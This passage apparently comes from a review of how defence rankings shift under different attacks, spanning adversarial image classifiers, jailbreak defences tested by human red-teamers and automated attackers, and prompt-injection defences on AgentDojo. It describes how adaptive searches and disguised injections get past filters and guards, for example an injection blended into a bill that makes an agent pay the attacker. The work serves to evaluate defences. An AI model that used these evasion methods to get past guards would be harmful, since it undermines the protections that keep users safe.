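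The published scores are not directly comparable, because each paper chose its own attack and some used only part of the test set. Croce and Hein provide a fairer comparison by running APGD-CE on all 25 classifiers with the same settings. The APGD-CE ranking disagrees with AutoAttack's on 116 of the 300 pairs, which is more than the published scores do. Rankings can therefore reverse even when every classifier is tested with the same attack. In this case, they reversed because APGD-CE failed much more often on some classifiers than on others.

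By contrast, the DLR attack alone disagrees with AutoAttack on only three pairs. Some agreement is inevitable because AutoAttack includes this attack, but it also includes APGD-CE, so inclusion alone does not explain the difference. For these classifiers, the choice of loss and targets mattered far more than running all four attacks.

Reversals were less common in Croce and Hein's smaller groups. AutoAttack reversed the published order of eight of 36 pairs among nine classifiers of handwritten digits, and one of ten pairs among five CIFAR-10 classifiers tested under the ℓ2 norm. None of these groups is a random sample, and some researchers did not reply to requests for their models. The classifiers also differ in size and training data, so the rankings compare finished models rather than training methods alone.

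### Thirty classifiers under more search

In the 2026 study, Scionis and colleagues examined what happens when the first evaluation is already strong. They took their 30 classifiers from the original developers and from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack score alongside its best known robust accuracy.

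AutoAttack tests one perturbation limit, ε, at a time. Scionis and colleagues used minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image. The results give the classifier's robust accuracy at every ε, which can be plotted as the robustness-perturbation curve.

They tested each classifier on 1,000 images under four norms. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they used ℓ0, which counts the changed values in an image, and ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of the changes. Each forward or backward pass through the classifier counted as one query.

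They divided the queries among a pool of seven attack algorithms, some of which they could also restart from random points or aim at particular wrong labels. At each step, they gave more queries to whichever attack brought the measured curve closest, per extra query, to the lowest curve the whole pool could produce. This gave three ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the one before. They designed the ensembles using 17 of the classifiers, and the ensembles came almost as close to the lowest curve on the other 13.

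At the standard limits, the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack in 62 of 90 combinations of classifier and norm. The ensemble was strongest under ℓ2, while AutoAttack did slightly better under ℓ∞. The comparison has no ℓ0 version of AutoAttack.

To rank the classifiers without choosing a limit, Scionis and colleagues use the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). They define it as the area under a classifier's curve divided by the area under the "defence frontier", the curve of an imaginary classifier that matches the best real one on every image. The area under a curve of this kind equals the average smallest fooling change, so the index can also be written as:

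DOI = average smallest fooling change for this classifier / average, over images, of the largest such value for any classifier in the pool

A DOI of 100% would mean that no other classifier in the pool did better on any image. The score depends on the pool, so adding a very robust classifier can lower the other classifiers' scores. If the attacks stay the same, though, the addition can't change the order of the existing classifiers, because their scores all share the same denominator.

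Tripling the number of queries left six of the eight DOI rankings the same. In the seventh, for CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the only difference was a tie between two classifiers at 4,000 queries. In the eighth, for CIFAR-10 under ℓ0, five of the 190 pairs swapped places, and no pair that swapped was more than 0.9 points apart at 4,000 queries.

The scores also changed very little. At the standard ℓ∞ limits, no classifier's robust accuracy fell by more than 0.6 points between the smallest and largest ensembles. By comparison, AutoAttack had lowered one published CIFAR-10 score by 40 points and others by less than one. By 4,000 queries, few hidden failures remained for these attacks to find.

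### Changing the size or type of perturbation

The ranking was much less stable when the perturbation limit changed. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten limits for each norm. Seventeen CIFAR-10 classifiers moved five or more places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two places under ℓ∞. Some of these moves may be noise, since a two-point gap between classifiers tested on 1,000 images could easily be due to chance.

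Other changes are much larger. The CIFAR-10 classifiers whose order reversed in the earlier ℓ2 example are C19 and C9 in the study's numbering. C19 loses its 12-point lead at larger limits and has a slightly lower DOI than C9, 59.5% against 60.4%. On ImageNet, I3 leads I1 by 9 points at the standard ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, but I1 overtakes it at a larger limit. I3 still has the higher DOI, but only by 0.9 points.

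The DOI does not require choosing a single limit, but it gives weight to perturbations far larger than some users care about. If an attacker can only make changes of ℓ2 size 0.5 or less, C19 is clearly the better choice, regardless of the DOI.

Testing at a few more perturbation sizes does not guarantee that the ranking holds between them. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that for any finite list of perturbation sizes, and any choice of winner at each size, there is a classification problem and a pair of classifiers that produces those results. Both classifiers can be perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs. The paper also gives an example in which the ranking of two classifiers reverses as the perturbation size grows under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

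Changing the norm affected the CIFAR-10 ranking even more. The table gives the DOI ranks of five of the 20 classifiers after 12,000 queries.

| Classifier | Norm used in training | ℓ0 rank | ℓ1 rank | ℓ2 rank | ℓ∞ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

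Across all 20 classifiers, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rankings disagree on 88 of 190 pairs (tau = 0.07), so knowing which of two classifiers is better under one norm barely helps predict which is better under the other. On ImageNet, the two rankings disagree on only six of 45 pairs (tau = 0.73).

The norms used in training probably explain much of the difference. All ten ImageNet classifiers were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, while the CIFAR-10 group mixes several norms. Among the 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained only against ℓ∞, the two rankings disagree on 20 of 66 pairs (30%), compared with 55% of the remaining pairs. Even 30% may overstate the disagreement, because most of these 12 have very similar DOIs under ℓ2.

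An early rejection also applies only to the norm tested. Under ℓ∞, C9's 4,000-query curve is below C6's 12,000-query curve at every perturbation size, so Scionis and colleagues reject C9 after a third of the full number of queries. But C9 ranks well above C6 under each of the other three norms. If the real attacker could change a few pixels by a large amount, a user who rejected C9 on the ℓ∞ result would have discarded the better classifier.

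### Where stronger attacks still change the order

The stable rankings in the 2026 study apply mainly to classifiers with usable gradients. Every attack in its pool is white-box and relies on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks can't faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients or contain steps with no gradient. For such a defence, increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 could leave a wrong ranking unchanged.

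Diffusion-based purification defences use an image-generating model to try to remove an attacker's changes from each image before classification. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), one of these defences had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under an earlier adaptive attack, compared with about 65% for the best purification defences that did not use diffusion. A stronger attack designed for diffusion models reduced its accuracy to 46.88%. That would put it well behind the non-diffusion defences, but the figures are not directly comparable because the 65% comes from different attacks.

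AutoAttack might not have exposed the weakness. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD adapted to the purification process was more effective than AutoAttack against this kind of defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks its gradients under some training settings. It describes the state of reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving".

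Once adversarially trained classifiers have been tested with AutoAttack or a similar attack, more search of the same kind is unlikely to change their ranking much. Defences that randomise, purify inputs or otherwise disrupt gradients can still change rank under an attack designed for them, so their rank doesn't mean much until they have been tested with one. Changing the norm or perturbation limit can reorder even thoroughly tested classifiers, so a ranking is only useful to someone who expects roughly the perturbations it was based on.

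## Jailbreak defences: automated, adaptive and human attacks compared

A jailbreak attacker has no perturbation limit and can write anything, over as many messages as the system allows. A judge then has to decide whether the model's answer was harmful. In the available matched comparisons, stronger attackers made defences look much worse but mostly didn't change their ranking. Changing the kind of attack affected the ranking more, and the choice of judge can affect it too.

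### Automated attacks against human red-teamers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) compared automated attacks with attacks by experienced red-teamers, who probe systems for weaknesses. Both used 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

Three of the four defences further train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RR, also known as Circuit Breakers, disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model to withstand changes to its internal activity, and DERTA teaches it to refuse even partway through an answer. The fourth, CYGNET, is a closed-source model that also uses circuit breaking.

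The six automated attacks were published algorithms with default settings, each limited to a single message. Two could use the model's gradients. The red-teamers had only a chat window, but they could hold a conversation and change tactics as they went. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
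|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) | 70.4% |

None of the three pairs among RR, LAT and DERTA changed order between the automated and human attacks. The automated attacks succeeded on 20 of the 240 requests against RR and 24 against LAT, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The red-teamers succeeded on 124 against RR and 181 against LAT. Someone choosing from the automated results could therefore reasonably have picked LAT, which did 24 percentage points worse than RR against people. LAT's lead over DERTA shrank from 58 points under automated attack to 12.5 under human attack.

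The only candidate for a reversal is CYGNET, which falls from first place to second, behind RR, but this pair does not count as a matched reversal. If it did, one pair out of six would be discordant. Li and colleagues took the automated-attack figures for CYGNET from its developers' paper instead of running the attacks themselves. That paper may have used a different system prompt, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing its figures directly with the human results.

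The human test also widened the threat model. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one message, so they do not disprove a claim that covers only single messages. Red-teamers' comments suggest that they attacked RR early in the project and LAT late, so practice could explain part of LAT's higher ASR and may have affected the ranking.

Measuring human effort by time would have changed the ranking and put LAT first. The average successful attack took 17.3 minutes against LAT, 13.9 against RR and 12.6 against DERTA. But these averages exclude failed attempts, and the red-teamers failed most often against RR.

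### Three frontier models under four kinds of attack

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, a point release of Fable 5. The study compares finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of any one safety method. It is useful here because its benchmark is large, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

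Franco used four kinds of attack. Static decorations encode, split or reframe the request in fixed ways. One-shot persuasion has another model rewrite the request using a persuasive strategy, without seeing how the target responds. Iterative refinement rewrites a prompt after each refusal, and tree search does the same for many candidate prompts at once, dropping the weak ones. Franco calls the last two adaptive because they use feedback, although neither was designed around these models. Iterative refinement covered only part of the benchmark, so it is not in the table.

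| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static decorations | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Persuasion, non-empty responses only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, non-empty responses only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Persuasion and tree search rank the three models in the same order. Persuasion clearly separates Opus 4.8 from Fable 5.1, but they are effectively tied under tree search, with 667 and 685 successes.

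Static decorations almost never worked, but they also ranked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the same order as the stronger attacks. In nearly 47,000 static attempts on each model, Franco had 80 successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5, a difference too large to be chance. With only 100 attempts per model, there would probably have been no successes against either.

The comparisons with Fable 5.1 are less well matched. Franco tested it some months after the other two and used a newer attacker model, which may have been stronger. Franco points out that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates fairly evenly. Instead, persuasion became far more effective and tree search became less effective on child safety requests. The change of attacker therefore probably doesn't explain all of the difference, but only rerunning the tests on Fable 5 with the newer attacker could show how much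 it explains.

#### Differences between harm categories

The order of the two models depends on the harm category. Opus 4.8 has a lower pooled attack success rate (ASR) than Fable 5.1, but a higher one on cybersecurity requests (9.24% versus 1.17%) and child safety requests (10.78% versus 5.02%). Fable 5.1 does worse in seven of the ten categories, and attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time on its weakest subcategory, psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 still has the lower overall ASR when each category is weighted equally, so the mix of requests does not decide the overall order.

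Across ten request categories with three pairs of models each, persuasion and tree search ranked the models in opposite orders in six of 30 comparisons, and one other comparison was tied under tree search. Only one of the six reversals has a gap larger than noise under both attacks. It occurs on child safety requests, where tree search succeeded 10.2% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1, while persuasion succeeded 0.1% and 4.6% of the time. The change of attacker model affects this pair too.

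#### Refusal rate and robustness

A model can score well either by declining to respond or by responding safely. The ASR combines the two:

ASR = share of attempts that draw a response × ASR among those responses

Here a response is any non-empty reply, including a written refusal. Franco's figures imply that about 84% of tree-search attempts drew a response from Opus 4.8, compared with about 52% from Fable 5. Among those responses, the ASR was 10.13% for Opus 4.8 and 9.74% for Fable 5, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fable 5's advantage under tree search therefore came almost entirely from returning empty replies more often. Under persuasion, the models' ASRs still differ widely when only responses are counted.

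An empty reply still stops the attacker, so the ordinary ASR correctly measures how much protection a model gave in this test. The conditional ASR is closer to what might happen if the developer made the model reply more often. It is only a rough guide, because each model replied to a different set of prompts, and a model that gives empty replies to the most dangerous requests is scored on an easier set. A comparison of the two models would also need their refusal rates on harmless requests.

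### Guards on the same model under different attacks

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* comes closer to the comparison needed to choose a defence. It tested 15 defences with the same 100 harmful requests and the same judge, and gives detailed results for the models Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The table shows results for four input guards, which screen a request before the model sees it, under three of the paper's five attacks on Vicuna.

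| Input guard | Machine-generated suffixes, 15 tries | Fixed template, 15 tries | Rewriting by another model, 80 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 100% | 94% |
| WildGuard | 3% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-safeguard | 18% | 18% | 62% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 0% | 94% |

The suffix and template attacks had the same number of tries, and both succeeded on over 90% of requests on unguarded Vicuna. Yet the two attacks rank four of the six pairs of guards in opposite orders, and three of those reversals are larger than noise. The perplexity filter, the extreme case, rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it catches random-looking suffixes but lets fluent text through.

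Replacing the fixed template with rewriting reverses the ranking of one pair of guards. Prompt Guard 2 leads GPT-OSS-safeguard by 18 points against the template but trails it by 32 points against rewriting. Rewriting had more tries than the template, but this advantage was the same against every guard.

WildGuard was the safest choice of the four guards on Vicuna because it came within two points of the best guard on each of the five attacks. A user who had tested only suffix attacks would have had no good reason to prefer it to the perplexity filter.

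Output guards, which check the model's answer as well as the request, show another clear reversal. A fixed template succeeded on 6% of requests against Llama Guard 3, 12% against GuardReasoner and 24% against WildGuard. Templates that disguise the request reversed that order, succeeding on 97%, 90% and 65%. A fourth guard, YuFeng-XGuard, ranked last both times, so three of the six pairs of guards changed order. The reversal between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard is far larger than noise, the one between GuardReasoner and WildGuard only just exceeds it, and the one between Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner does not. Against the other three attacks, the first three guards were within five points of each other.

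A raw count of discordant pairs can also make a tie look like a reversal. Four defences that add text to the user's prompt had ASRs between 1% and 82% against the suffix attack on GPT-3.5. Under rewriting, all four had ASRs between 93% and 97%, about the same as with no defence. Five of the six pairs changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.67, but none of the gaps under rewriting is larger than noise.

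A single scale of attack strength does not fully explain these results, because the kind of attack also matters. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) similarly reports that which of two jailbreak attacks works better depends on the type of defence.

*CASCADE* selected its attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, so it may have missed attacks that would defeat a particular guard. Few matched tests use attacks designed around each jailbreak defence. Nasr and colleagues defeated Circuit Breakers and RPO (one of the four defences that add text) with adaptive attacks, but not in a matched comparison.

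### How the judge can change the order

Deciding whether a response is harmful takes judgement, unlike checking whether an image classifier's label is correct. Early jailbreak studies often made this judgement by keyword matching. In 2024, HarmBench supplied a standard set of requests and a classifier trained to detect whether a response carries out the requested behaviour. StrongREJECT, also from 2024, introduced an automated grader that scores how harmful a response is. It showed that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning that the model did not refuse but its response was of little use.

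#### When judge errors matter

A judge that makes mistakes does not necessarily change the ranking. Let r be the share of real successes that it catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues can then be rearranged as:

measured ASR = f + (r − f) × true ASR

If r and f are the same for every defence, and r is greater than f, the defence with the higher true ASR also has the higher expected score. The judge's errors shrink the gaps between defences but can reverse their order only by chance.

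A judge that misses most harmful responses can make defences impossible to tell apart. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 human-labelled responses. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model given a short grading prompt, caught 5.9%. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, a true gap of 20 points between two defences would shrink to about one point.

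Absolute scores in Gao's figures also vary widely with the choice of judge. People labelled about 45% of the responses as harmful. The HarmBench classifier would give an ASR of about 53%, while the three chat models would give about 36%, 8% and 3%. The comparison favours the HarmBench classifier, because the responses come from its own validation set and Gao did not tune the prompts for the chat models.

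A judge can systematically reverse a ranking only if its error rates differ between defences. Suppose that the true ASR is 5% for defence A and 15% for defence B, and that the judge catches 95% of real successes against both. If it wrongly flags 16% of failed attacks on A as successes but only 2% on B, the measured ASRs are 20% and 16%, and B appears safer. Strong defences are especially prone to false alarms because nearly all attacks on them fail, and only failed attacks can be wrongly flagged.

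#### Where uneven errors come from

Gao found that adding one refusal sentence to the front of a harmful response made the three chat models used as judges change their verdict in 39% to 88% of the cases they had judged correctly. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in only 0.4%. A defence that taught a model to apologise and then comply could therefore look very safe to some judges. Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth did something similar, opening with a refusal or with defensive or educational framing before giving the harmful content.

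Circuit Breakers makes a model produce garbled text when it encounters unsafe content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that this may make judges less accurate, but did not test this. In *CASCADE*, the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on 90% of responses from defended models and 82% of responses from undefended ones. The samples were small and included deliberately difficult cases, so the gap may not be typical.

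*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that how easily an attacker can fool an LLM judge depends heavily on the judge's prompt and model.

Using several judges can show whether a ranking depends on how strict they are. Franco's five judges confirmed between 20.0% and 66.5% of the attempts that reached them. Fable 5 had the lowest ASR however many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 scored slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, but Fable 5.1 scored worse when three or more were required. Franco describes this as a reversal, but the gaps at one and two votes are within noise, so the stricter rule separated two models that the lenient rule had left tied.

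The panel had a much larger effect on the ranking of attacks. A single model scored responses during each attack, and the panel then confirmed only 15.5% of the apparent successes of iterative refinement against Opus 4.8, compared with 54.4% for tree search. This lowered the ASR of iterative refinement from about 49% to 7.7% and that of tree search from about 16% to 8.5%, which put tree search slightly ahead.

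In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous on several requests and usually wrong, so agreement between judges does not guarantee that they are right. The paper also found that judges did little better than chance, but people labelled only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. These responses determine an ASR, but they leave out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. This helps to explain why the HarmBench classifier was right about 90% of the time in Gao's sample and close to half the time in this one.

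#### More tries also mean more false alarms

With an image classifier, a longer search for attacks can only bring measured robustness closer to its true value. This is not true of jailbreaks if the judge that decides whether a response is harmful can raise false alarms, because these accumulate over repeated tries just as real successes do. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, 1,000 tries against a defence that never fails have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

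*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

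Multiplying a measured ASR by the judge's precision is only safe if that precision was measured on the same defence and attack. In Gao's data, nearly half of all responses were harmful, and 83.5% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier were. If a strong defence reduced the true ASR to 2% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 11% of flagged responses would be harmful. Multiplying by 83.5% would give a corrected ASR of about 15%, more than seven times the true rate.

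Reading the flagged responses avoids this problem. Li and colleagues had people check all 630 responses that GPT-4o had flagged in the automated attacks, and the reviewers rejected 166. For the human jailbreaks, GPT-4o was the final filter after human review, and it accepted 88.4% of the reviewed jailbreaks against RR, 88.7% against LAT and 94.3% against DERTA. Without that filter, the human ASRs would be about 58%, 85% and 93%, and the order of the three defences would be the same.

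## Prompt injection defences: fixed test strings against adaptive attackers

Whether a prompt injection worked is easier to judge than whether an answer is harmful, because a program can check if the agent made the payment or sent the email that the attacker wanted. Ranking the defences is still hard because adaptive attackers defeat most of them, sometimes so thoroughly that few differences remain. The largest matched study contains ten reversals larger than noise. Nine involve PIGuard, a filter that blocked every static attack on the main benchmark but under adaptive attack fell behind other defences, mostly ones that restrict what the agent may do.

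### AgentDojo and the defences tested on it

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools in four settings, or suites: Banking, Slack, Travel and Workspace. Each test case pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an action the attacker wants, such as sending money to another account. The benchmark plants the attacker's text in something the agent will read, lets the agent run, and checks whether it completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's action. In the usual static attack, the planted text is a fixed message that poses as an important note from the user.

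Prompt-level defences leave the untrusted text in place and add guidance around it. Spotlighting marks the text with delimiters, sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and a third defence adds a reminder that the agent should not follow instructions in the text.

Filters screen the text before the agent reads it. PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI are small classifiers for detecting injections, while DataFilter is a language model that returns the text with any injected instructions removed. A third family includes models such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which their developers fine-tuned to ignore instructions that appear in data.

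System-level defences limit the agent's actions, so they don't have to recognise an injection. *AutoDojo* tests four of them:

- Progent has a language model write rules for each user request, then checks every tool call against those rules.
- DRIFT plans the sequence of tool calls in advance and has a language model check whether each action follows the plan.
- CaMeL turns the user's request into a program without looking at any untrusted text, and checks where each value in a tool call came from.
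- ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive value in it came from untrusted text rather than from the user.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 jailbreak and prompt injection defences with four kinds of attack. The first used the model's gradients. The second used a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which proposed an attack, received the response and a score, and tried again. The third was an evolutionary search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising injections, using up to 800 queries per case. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

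Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate (ASR) against MetaSecAlign from a reported 2% to 96%. The ASR was about 90% or more against spotlighting, sandwiching and three filters (ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor), and 100% against StruQ. PIGuard did best among the filters, with an ASR of 71%.

These figures show that the defences' performance collapsed, but they can't show whether the ranking reversed, because each defence was evaluated on its original test. StruQ, for example, had to stop an attacker from making the model print a fixed phrase, while the filters had to protect a tool-using agent.

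An appendix comes much closer to a matched comparison. It gives the ASR of the static attack and of the search against seven add-on defences on four models, using 80 AgentDojo cases. (The match is imperfect, because the attacker had a description of MELON's design and the researchers excluded some infeasible cases for ProtectAI.)

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed against every defence, so it gave no ranking, whereas the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. On the other three models, 18 of the 63 pairs of defences changed order between the two attacks, but no pair differed by more than noise under both.

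PIGuard had the lowest static ASR on all three of those models, tied with MELON on two. It also had the lowest ASR under the search, by at least 18 percentage points. Someone who chose PIGuard from the static results would have chosen the best of the seven defences, though the search still defeated it in 61% to 71% of cases.

At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios used to compare people with the search, which succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The competition's results can't be used to rank the defences either, because each defence guarded a different pair of tasks.

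### Ten defences under the same adaptive search

*AutoDojo* tests ten defences on five models, and every defence faces the same search with the same budget. The search repeats three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, reads a list of earlier injections with the number of times each one succeeded, and works out why they succeeded or failed.
2. It writes one new injection.
3. The benchmark runs the defended agent on that injection and adds the number of successes to the list.

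After six rounds, the search returns its best new injection. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and sees only the success counts. Each injection is also scored on every user task that involves reading the same text, because a real attacker would not know what the user had asked for.

The main results cover 389 cases from Banking, Slack and Travel. The researchers left out Workspace because, in early tests, agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases.

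Four of the defences illustrate the rank calculation. On GPT-4o-mini, their order under the static attack is PIGuard (0.0%), DRIFT (2.6%), ProtectAI (7.2%) and DataFilter (12.6%). Under the adaptive search, the order is DRIFT (6.4%), ProtectAI (15.4%), PIGuard (28.0%) and DataFilter (33.4%). PIGuard drops from first to third, which reverses two of the six pairs, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

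The results for all ten defences on GPT-4o-mini look more stable:

| Defence | Family | Static ASR | Static rank | Adaptive ASR | Adaptive rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | System-level | 0.0% | 1= | 0.0% | 1 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 1= | 28.0% | 6 |
| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 3 | 6.4% | 3 |
| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4 | 4.4% | 2 |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 5 | 15.4% | 5 |
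| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 6 | 7.7% | 4 |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 7 | 33.4% | 7 |
| Reminder | Prompt-level | 39.3% | 8 | 40.4% | 8 |
| Spotlighting | Prompt-level | 51.7% | 9 | 46.8% | 9 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 10 | 49.4% | 10 |

Six of the 45 pairs change order, and tau is 0.72. The smaller example had a much lower tau partly because it left out the three weakest defences, which stayed at the bottom. Tau for one set of defences may therefore be a poor predictor of tau for another.

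Four of the six reversals are larger than noise under both attacks. In those four reversals, PIGuard falls behind DRIFT, ROPE, ProtectAI and Progent. Without PIGuard, only two of the remaining 36 pairs change order.

The next table gives the same calculation for other models. It also includes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life. The researchers tested nine of the defences on it. A reversal is clear if both gaps would be unlikely to arise by chance (p below 0.05) if every case were independent.

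| Benchmark | Model | Pairs that changed order | Tau | Clear reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 6 of 45 | 0.72 | 4 |
| AgentDojo | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5 of 45 | 0.78 | 0 |
| AgentDojo | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 12 of 45 | 0.47 | 3 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4-mini | 14 of 45 | 0.28 | 2 |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 36 | 0.89 | 1 |
| AgentDyn | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4 of 36 | 0.78 | 0 |

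In total, 43 of 252 pairs (17%) change order, but only ten (4%) are clear reversals. Nine of the ten are on AgentDojo, and all nine involve PIGuard. The tenth is on AgentDyn, where Progent overtakes ProtectAI.

The low tau for GPT-5.4-mini is mostly noise. No defence on that model had a static ASR above 3.6%, so the top and bottom of the ranking differ by only a few cases.

Even a count of ten may be too high, because the 389 AgentDojo cases are not independent. They contain only 21 attacker goals, and a single well-written injection can succeed on many user tasks, so the true noise is larger than this test allows for. The researchers ran each configuration once and say they do not treat small differences as findings.

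#### A model that the attacks rarely fool

The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is missing from the table because its results can't support a ranking. The static attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases with no defence. Seven of the ten defences scored zero, which reflects the model's own resistance rather than the quality of the defences. The adaptive search reached no more than 1.8% against any defence.

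Ranking defences for a model like this one needs a stronger attack or many more test cases. Differences between the defences would be clearer on a weaker model, but the order might not carry over. PIGuard's adaptive attack success rate was clearly higher than ProtectAI's on GPT-4o-mini but slightly lower on Gemini-2.5-Flash (4.6% versus 6.4%).

#### Adaptive scores below static ones

The adaptive search did worse than the static attack against several weak defences and against models with no defence. On undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash, it succeeded in 34.7% of cases, compared with 50.4% for the static attack. Static injections are blunt commands, which work well when nothing blocks them. The search tends to produce subtler text that gets past filters but is less effective at getting the agent to follow instructions.

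The rule against returning an existing attack also lowers some of the adaptive scores. Counting every case where either attack succeeds would remove this effect. The published totals don't show how many such cases there are, but the number must be at least the higher of the two totals. If we score each defence on GPT-4o-mini by that higher total, five of the six pairs still change order and the sixth, DRIFT and ROPE, becomes a tie. The reversals involving PIGuard don't depend on the rule.

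The results on undefended models also show that the adaptive search is not simply a stronger version of the static attack. PIGuard fell in the ranking because the search found a kind of text that PIGuard fails to detect.

#### How the choice of adaptive attack matters

PIGuard and DataFilter swap places twice on GPT-4o-mini as the attack changes, so even a ranking from an adaptive attack may not hold under another. PIGuard leads under the static attack, with an attack success rate of 0.0% versus 12.6%. DataFilter leads under the best of four earlier adaptive attacks, run with the same number of queries (5.7% versus 18.1%). PIGuard leads again under the new search (28.0% versus 33.4%), though that gap is within noise.

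More search of the same kind had less effect. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the ASR was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after 12. With one DeepSeek model in place of Gemini-3.1-Pro, the ASR was 26.2%, and with another it was 24.9%. These changes are all much smaller than the 12.6-point gap between PIGuard and ProtectAI, although the researchers did not repeat the variations on ProtectAI.

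Access to the model's internals may help attackers less in prompt injection than in attacks on image classifiers. *AutoDojo* cites a 2026 study by Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, which found that a black-box search worked better on AgentDojo than GCG, a white-box attack that uses gradients.

### Why filters do badly on vague requests

PIGuard deletes sentences that look like instructions. In one Banking case, the static attack was a message telling the agent to send money, and PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The adaptive attack had no sentence that read as an instruction and looked like part of the bill the user had asked the agent to pay, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

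This kind of attack works best when the agent has to decide what to do based on text it reads. The researchers sorted user requests into three groups. A fully specified request names the action and all its details. A "param-open" request names the action, but the agent must look up a detail, such as the amount. With an "action-open" request, the agent must find the action itself in the text, as when a user asks it to do everything on a to-do list.

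The adaptive ASRs on GPT-4o-mini show how much the type of request matters:

| Defence | Fully specified | Param-open | Action-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

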